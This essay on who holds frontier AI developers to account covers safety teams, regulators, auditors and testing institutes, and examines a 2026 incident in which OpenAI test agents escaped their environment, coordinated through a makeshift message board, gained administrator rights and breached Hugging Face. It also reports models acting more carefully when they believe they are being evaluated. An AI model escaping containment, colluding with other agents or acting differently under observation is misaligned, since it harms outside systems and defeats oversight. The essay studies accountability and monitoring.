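# Safety Teams, Regulators and Auditors: Who Holds AI Developers to Account, and in What Words

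## The three roles and the powers each one has

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mostly decide for themselves how to test those models, how safe the models must be, and when to release them. Three kinds of institution check those decisions. Safety teams work for the developer and test its models, set or apply its safety rules, or respond to incidents. Regulators are public bodies with legal power to demand information, investigate or penalise. Third-party auditors come from outside both the developer and its customers, and check the developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. Since 2023 some governments have also run testing institutes, which examine models but cannot penalise anyone.

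Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would carry out any extra scrutiny, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The comparison is still hard to dispute, because most rich countries require inspections of company accounts and food.

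### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use "accountability" more loosely, as a term of praise close in meaning to openness or good conduct, but Bovens wanted a sense narrow enough to establish whether an organisation is accountable at all. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly work, breaks the relation into much the same steps.

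The definition excludes transparency on its own. A developer that posts a long safety document on its website informs the public, but no particular body is required to read it or has the power to question the company about it or act afterwards. Bovens treats such transparency as only a precondition for accountability. The definition also excludes consultation before a decision, because accountability looks back at what the actor did. Consequences must be possible, though the forum may never impose any. They range from fines to a veto over a decision to the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television.

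The forum that judges can also differ from the one that punishes. Bovens's examples are ombudsmen and public audit offices, which in many countries can expose mismanagement and recommend changes but leave it to parliament to pressure the minister. An outside AI auditor is usually in the same position. It can find fault, but a board or regulator has to act on the finding for it to have any effect.

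Obligation is the harder element to apply. Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, and gives voluntary audits as an example. He also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give whatever account it likes. A developer that allows outside checks this year but may refuse them next year is a borderline case, and much of the outside checking of frontier AI works this way.

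### Kinds of checker and kinds of check

Older industries sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, a company examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer, or someone acting for one, examines the supplier, as when a hospital tests a diagnostic model before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is neither seller nor buyer, such as the accounting firm that examines a company's books. These labels describe the examiner's relationship to the company, which is an imperfect guide to the quality of the check. A hospital whose patients could be harmed may examine a model more thoroughly than an auditor paid by the company, and the company's own staff know best where to look.

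The words "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" describe what the checker does and how much readers can rely on the result. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, a set of rules that link a model's capabilities to required safeguards, and promises in it to test every new model's skill at breaking into computer networks. The safety team has the model attack fifty practice networks and counts how many it gets into. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An outsider then audits the team's work, which means examining it against stated criteria and reporting a conclusion. The auditor checks that the team ran all fifty tests, on the version the company later released, with as many attempts as the framework requires. The auditor may find no fault even if the model broke into every network, because the audit covers whether the company kept its promise.

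Assurance is the degree of confidence that an examination justifies, given its access, scope and method. An auditor who read the raw logs and interviewed the engineers can offer much more assurance than one who worked from a summary written by the company, even if both reach the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They also point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

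Confidence in the procedure does not automatically justify confidence in the model. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) reports an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. Models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when they believed they were talking to employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but an auditor could still truthfully confirm that a test ran exactly as promised when the test itself made the model look more careful than it is with ordinary users.

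### Safety teams and the three lines model

A safety team depends on the developer, which employs and pays it, but it also sees more than anyone else. Its members can test a model at checkpoints during training, months before outsiders hear of it, and can watch how colleagues use it inside the company. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, he used the access of Anthropic's own risk teams as the benchmark for theirs.

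The company writes the rules that determine what its safety team can stop, and it can rewrite them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) noted that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause development or deployment if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, expected those commitments to come under strain. A pause would be extremely costly, which gives the people involved strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. In many cases the people who evaluate a model during training also build it, and they may play down a worrying result without quite noticing.

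The company also controls what the team publishes. If the team wrongly clears a model, it answers to its managers, who wanted the model released. An employee who objects is in an even weaker position. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

Large companies in other industries handle this problem with the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Most listed companies use it, and it is especially popular with banks. The first line is the operating staff, who provide the product and are responsible for managing its risks; in a bank, these are the people who make the loans. The second line is the risk function, which helps the operating staff with expertise but also monitors and challenges them. The third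 line is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations and examines whether the other two lines do their work properly. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside all three lines and are even more independent.

Unlike the other roles, internal audit is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. It reports there because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most of its members work part-time and rely on what the executives choose to tell them. Under the model, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how reliable those estimates are, for instance by reporting that the method behind them is flawed. Internal audit in this sense is a standing function, but many writers on AI use the phrase for any audit that a company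 does on itself, which is a much weaker check.

An AI safety team fits this scheme badly. When its members train a model to refuse dangerous requests, they are building part of the product, which is first-line work. The same people may then measure how well the refusals hold up and argue for delaying the release, which is second-line work. Some also test the company's own methods for failures, as an internal auditor might. Schuett suggests that internal auditors with enough technical skill could probe models for deception much as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does. But using similar techniques does not give a safety team an internal auditor's route to the board, and without that route, management can decide whether to pass on the results of a stress test.

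On the public evidence available to Schuett in 2024, frontier developers did not seem to have the parts of the model that would resolve this, namely a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit function. OpenAI's Preparedness team covered only catastrophic risks, and the equivalent council at Google DeepMind dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. Schuett concedes that companies may have had structures they did not make public, and they may have added some since. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still found that assurance was largely confined to a few technical domains. Outside assurance mostly did not cover risks from a company's internal use of its models before release.

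Internal audit is probably worth having, because a board deciding whether to overrule its executives needs a source of information other than those executives. Schuett gives the example of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because members felt that he had withheld important information, and then lost the fight that followed. A board with its own source of facts might have acted earlier or differently, though Schuett declines to claim so. Internal audit also has known weaknesses, since it slows work down, senior management can capture it, and its quality depends on the people who staff it.

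### Regulators

The state employs a regulator's staff and pays them from public money or a levy on the industry. The law determines what the regulator can demand to see, which may be a great deal or very little, and what it can stop or punish. Of the three bodies, only the regulator fully fits Bovens's definition, because the company must answer to it and it can impose the consequences itself. If the regulator gets something wrong, the company can go to court, and legislators can change the regulator's powers or budget.

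Car safety has a mature regulator. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies in the seats, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares this with federal practice on AI. In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do this.

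Britain is not much further along in law. In a press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government promised to explore how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. A regulator with the relevant power could have ordered them not to. California and the European Union have passed laws that do give public bodies some power over frontier developers, though in each case there are limits on what those bodies can see and when they can step in.

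### Third-party auditors

A third-party auditor is usually a private firm or nonprofit, and the company it examines usually chooses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test some models, but it is about right for private assessors of unreleased models.

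Auditors depend on developers for access as well as money. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Those companies supplied access to models and "tokens", meaning free use of them. METR has no other way to examine a model that is not on sale. According to Schuett, METR sees itself as a research organisation rather than an auditor, although Schuett and others class it as an auditor.

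An auditor's contract with the developer determines what it may look at and publish. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant access to non-public information under one-off agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting audit. The auditor cannot stop a release. At most it can refuse to sign off or say publicly that the company turned it away, and a company that has made no binding commitment can go ahead anyway.

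In September 2026, Amodei proposed loosening these terms. The outside evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish their findings. The company could still redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Krywko asked two people with experience of the field about the proposal, and neither liked it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought that including a right to redact in the very first draft already revealed the intent behind the proposal. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

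Chiodo and Edwards were equally doubtful about giving auditors a desk in the developer's offices. Chiodo worried that auditors would make friends with the staff over Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. These aims conflict, because an auditor who spends enough time with engineers to understand their work will tend to see things their way, and one who keeps a distance will miss a lot. Financial auditors have the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues borrow some of the usual remedies: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies.

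An AI auditor faces few consequences for a bad audit. Krywko found no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, so it is hard to show that an auditor fell short. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can discipline firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the authority to revoke accreditation. For now, the main penalty is a damaged reputation, and an auditor can also lose business over accurate findings that its client dislikes.

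### Government testing institutes

Government testing institutes are public bodies like regulators, but they depend on the developers' cooperation much as auditors do. The largest is Britain's. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park AI summit.

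The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their release. It can publish its results, though it often does so in aggregate. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes an overview of two years of testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now run the institute, and signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors on 30 November.

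AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and in autumn 2026 a company and a foreign government each showed that they could withhold access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. About two weeks later, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported the White House's request and its stated reason, which was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. The Trump administration had dropped the request by 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the *Telegraph*. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reported Narayan's assurance the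 same day that pre-release access would continue, and the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is in a weaker state. The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired that person within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

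It is also no longer clear whom the centre answers to. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered a finding. They also cannot look up what the tests should cover. In September CBS News'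 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it.

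## The Hugging Face incident inside OpenAI: who noticed and who could stop it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models in an isolated environment when they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Only OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test, because it was internal. They had seen related behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the test was still running when the break-in began on 11 July.

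Much of what the public knows about those weeks comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, the company describes its own conduct. Journalists, outside researchers and some employees have since added to these accounts.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because a refusal shows little about a model's skill. The models worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without a human directing each one. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never meant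 to release.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network. In May, agents in training runs began using that server to leave messages for one another and, within two weeks, to reach the internet. ExploitGym's difficulty later encouraged the same behaviour. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

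### The warnings before the break-in

In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or explained whether it had the authority to stop the training runs. Training continued, and the research model behind the July break-in learned its habits while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced this model, it found that the model probed its surroundings more often as training went on and was sometimes rewarded for it. Besides closing the gap in the network, stopping the runs in May might therefore have changed the model.

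The next warning reached people whose job was to respond. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

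OpenAI does not explain that advice or identify who had final authority, and the agents kept their administrator rights for another week. One possible reason for the advice is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert traced to one can look like a sign that the test is working. That reasoning would hold for activity inside the test environment, but it is much weaker for agents that were passing messages between separate runs and moving through the company's network.

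The agents interrupted themselves by accident when they sent so much traffic to the package server that it failed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident. They found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server, and this time they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had blocked the weakness they knew about, rebuilt the server and told its vendor, JFrog. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the message board.

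Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart. It says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were not aware of the earlier message board or of the significance of agents communicating with one another.

That is hard to reconcile with the events of 27 June, when OpenAI's own responders identified the message board. Eight days later, the leaders of incident response still did not know about it. OpenAI's post mentions only the late-May observation when it discusses what these leaders had missed. OpenAI describes the 27 June alert only in the body of the technical report, and omits it from both the post's timeline of sixteen events and the table of key technical events at the end of the report.

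The company says the information was lost because agents can behave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising such behaviour may take people from several teams, including security and alignment, the field that tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. This explanation is plausible. Security staff who find a compromised server will repair it and then have little reason to hold up the tests. An alignment researcher would probably have worried more about why agents on separate tasks were cooperating at all, which a new server would not change. But the explanation does not account for the decision of 27 June, when the responders understood what the agents were doing and let them continue.

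### From the break-in to the disclosure

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI had handled two security alerts about ExploitGym agents in three weeks but had not connected them with the attack.

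The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own network. Agents had gone on to gain administrator access to one of the company's research computing clusters. There they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Responders began shutting down active ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised some that it had already replaced. It also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

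OpenAI took days to stop everything connected with the test, though by this stage nobody there seems to have doubted that it had to stop. On 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, which suggests that responders had no dependable way to do this in July.

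In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate for the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, but the technical report treats that intrusion as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI confirmed the link only after comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had announced the attack five days before OpenAI's disclosure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had breached the platform.

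Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, also criticized the tone of the statement, which he called "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating.

### CrowdStrike's role

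OpenAI brought in outside help for that investigation, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. OpenAI says CrowdStrike's task was to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done on both networks and to help identify changes to OpenAI's technology, policies and procedures.

CrowdStrike was a hired adviser, not a third-party auditor. OpenAI brought it in to assist the company's lawyers, and has not described any criteria CrowdStrike used to judge the response. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because this can help keep the findings out of later lawsuits, though OpenAI has not given that as its reason. CrowdStrike's involvement makes it less likely that OpenAI got the technical facts badly wrong. It offers little assurance about the decisions of 27 June or 7 July, because OpenAI has not indicated that CrowdStrike reviewed them.

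METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did publish findings under their own names. But according to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out every warning before the tests resumed.

### The warnings in employees' emails

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

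OpenAI's own findings support the substance of the complaint. Before the incident, the company had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. The emails, as the *Times* describes them, show that executives heard about weak monitoring and gave the release schedule as a reason to continue. They do not establish that executives knew about the message board or that the employees had ExploitGym in mind.

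*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the *Times* investigation, reports the response of OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting concerns, and acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. But the two employees said colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that each time the company either ignored them or acted very slowly. Employees also told the *Times* that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

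A channel for reporting concerns would have helped with the late-May observation, which never reached the right people. The emails went straight to executives who could have slowed the tests, so such a channel would have made no difference to them. To get past those executives, the employees would have needed a route to the board, such as the internal audit function that Schuett proposed. OpenAI does have a board-level Safety and Security Committee, as well as a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff that makes recommendations to management. In the company's account of the incident, neither body appears until after the break-in. Staff had another reason to be cautious about pressing such a warning after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October, as Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported.

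### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its most capable new models, the Astra class, monitoring is required for every use that involves tools. The monitors check for behavior such as deception, cheating and attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.

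Staff who receive such a page may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was to let a run continue. On 27 June, the people on call knew that the alert was real but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause the run if the alert was severe.

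If everyone meets both half-hour targets, a pause comes within an hour. On 11 July the agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC, and OpenAI's first confirmed record of them running commands on one of its servers is from 16:07. A pause within an hour would have prevented most of the damage, though perhaps not the first leak.

How often the rule applies depends on what counts as severe. OpenAI gives violating a critical security boundary as an example, but in August it was still developing its framework for grading alerts. It also describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, whereas the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool. The rule might therefore not cover a repeat of the June alert, unless the chain-of-thought monitors caught the same behaviour.

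OpenAI is confident that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged the security team, by its estimate more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting that type of behaviour. Testing them on the same incident gives little evidence of how they will handle a different one. An earlier page also would not have been enough by itself, since the break-in happened even though responders had received and understood an alert two weeks before.

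The planned changes to escalation address that problem more directly. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it is adding rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, who can pause a run or isolate a system, and who can approve a restart. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. Meanwhile, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its own teams in attacking its defences.

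### Technical and organisational failures

OpenAI and its critics agree more than their tone suggests. Axios, which also noted a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, concluded that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Of its two documents of 26 August, the technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post concedes more by saying they "should have".

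They disagree more about why it happened. In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents. Later findings make "rare" harder to accept. In September, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (CNA/Reuters, 2026) reported that outside researchers had found agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI had already said in its August report that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but that it had found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a largely dormant German programming wiki for their own purposes for about two months. In the same story, a member of Congress complained that OpenAI had refused to answer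 questions from him and a colleague about similar incidents.

Several of the failures were technical. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server, and training had rewarded some of the habits that led them to look. Hugging Face also had undiscovered weaknesses. No developer can promise to find every such flaw first, and 杨 lists Google, Meta and Anthropic among the other companies whose models have left test environments and attacked outside systems.

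OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block hacking because they would have spoiled the measurement, but it could have monitored the agents with technology it already had. The company says its monitoring had focused on internal coding work rather than research. On that account, the gap came more from priorities than from engineering limits.

The decisions to let the June run continue and to restart the tests in July were organisational failures, as was the executives' reply to the emails. Technical flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why agents were still running more than six weeks after staff first saw them reach the internet without permission. The critics have the better case here, and the strongest evidence for it is in OpenAI's own report.

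Critics differ on the remedy. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, wants the company to replace its management and the board to be held liable if it does nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit research group, blamed poor security and careless training that made the models prone to dangerous behaviour, though he thought other AI companies were not much better.

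According to 杨, OpenAI admitted in late September that the new safeguards had failed to stop one of its newest models from reaching the internet. It also admitted that a search of past records had found earlier unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed. The company then paused training of its most powerful models.

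## METR's investigations: outside access on agreed terms

METR has no legal power to make a company show it anything, so it negotiates the terms of each assessment with the developer beforehand. It did this on a large scale twice in 2026, first for a survey of risks at four companies and then for an assessment at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers have their own reasons to accept outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but could not publish all the evidence behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can read this evidence and report their conclusions. The public then relies on the evaluators' word instead of the company's, which is an improvement only if the evaluators were free to examine the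 evidence and say what they found.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Most outside assessments examine a single model around the time of its public release, so they miss much of its earlier use inside the company. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced that it would instead periodically assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

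The pilot began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the month from 16 February. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own tests and added evidence from public sources. One METR researcher had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee initiated.

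METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four about the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but could not have kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down.

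METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the depth of access allowed METR to reach a conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Under some previous agreements, METR also had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for review and approval, but this time no company had the right to approve the public report. The four companies received a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response.

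But a company could also leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. This could bias the published record, because a company that receives a damning private report has the most reason to leave. METR's general approach to secrecy makes such departures hard to detect. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer has shared an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by a codename. The public can read the completed assessments but can't tell how many others ended because a company left.

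METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It needs good working relationships with the companies, and this influenced both the offer of a silent exit and smaller decisions. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of little help in judging which of the four is least careful.

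A reader commenting under METR's summary described the imbalance well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments by any assessor to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The redaction summary statement

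The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR therefore included a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, assuring readers that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, no company had removed information important to METR's conclusions.

The statement is useful because METR has seen the passages that readers have not. If a company insists on removing something important, METR can attach a "qualified" statement, which warns readers that something significant is missing without revealing what it is. Accountants use the same word when they approve a company's books with a reservation. The company therefore has a reason to compromise, since an unexplained warning may harm it more than a carefully worded disclosure.

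An earlier version of the idea appears in METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In that case Anthropic wrote the report and METR commented on it. METR found that, on balance, Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified its redactions, and that the public version marked them accurately.

The statement depends on METR's opinion of what is important. In the four-company pilot, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, and it did not qualify the statement when companies removed interesting details that supported its main claims. The statement also covers only METR's conclusions. If an assessment does not consider a company's safeguards, facts about them cannot be important to its conclusions, so the company can remove those facts without triggering a warning. This limitation mattered more in the OpenAI investigation, because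 METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out safeguards, among other subjects.

### What METR wanted and what OpenAI allowed

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents like it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Independent researchers would lead the investigation or review it in depth. They would establish what the agents did, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

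OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms and their own work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was on a contract with METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six after two further invitations.

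| What METR proposed in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, after two requests for more data |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
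| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site and further drafting elsewhere |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it also meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same thing again or something worse.

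The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed to the incident. Six resembled questions in METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the one about the test, which was also the most likely to support its view that unusual circumstances had caused the incident. The investigators' answer partly supported that view. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and an impossible task drives an agent to look for ways to cheat.

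OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. This is longer than the week that Forlini reported, although nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to its package server that day, but checking whether this was the first time was out of scope.

None of the seven questions concerned the conduct of OpenAI's staff, so they did not cover the responders' decision to let a test continue after the alert of 27 June or the decision to restart testing on 7 July, although both fell within the period under investigation. The two sides also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

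### How the investigators checked the evidence

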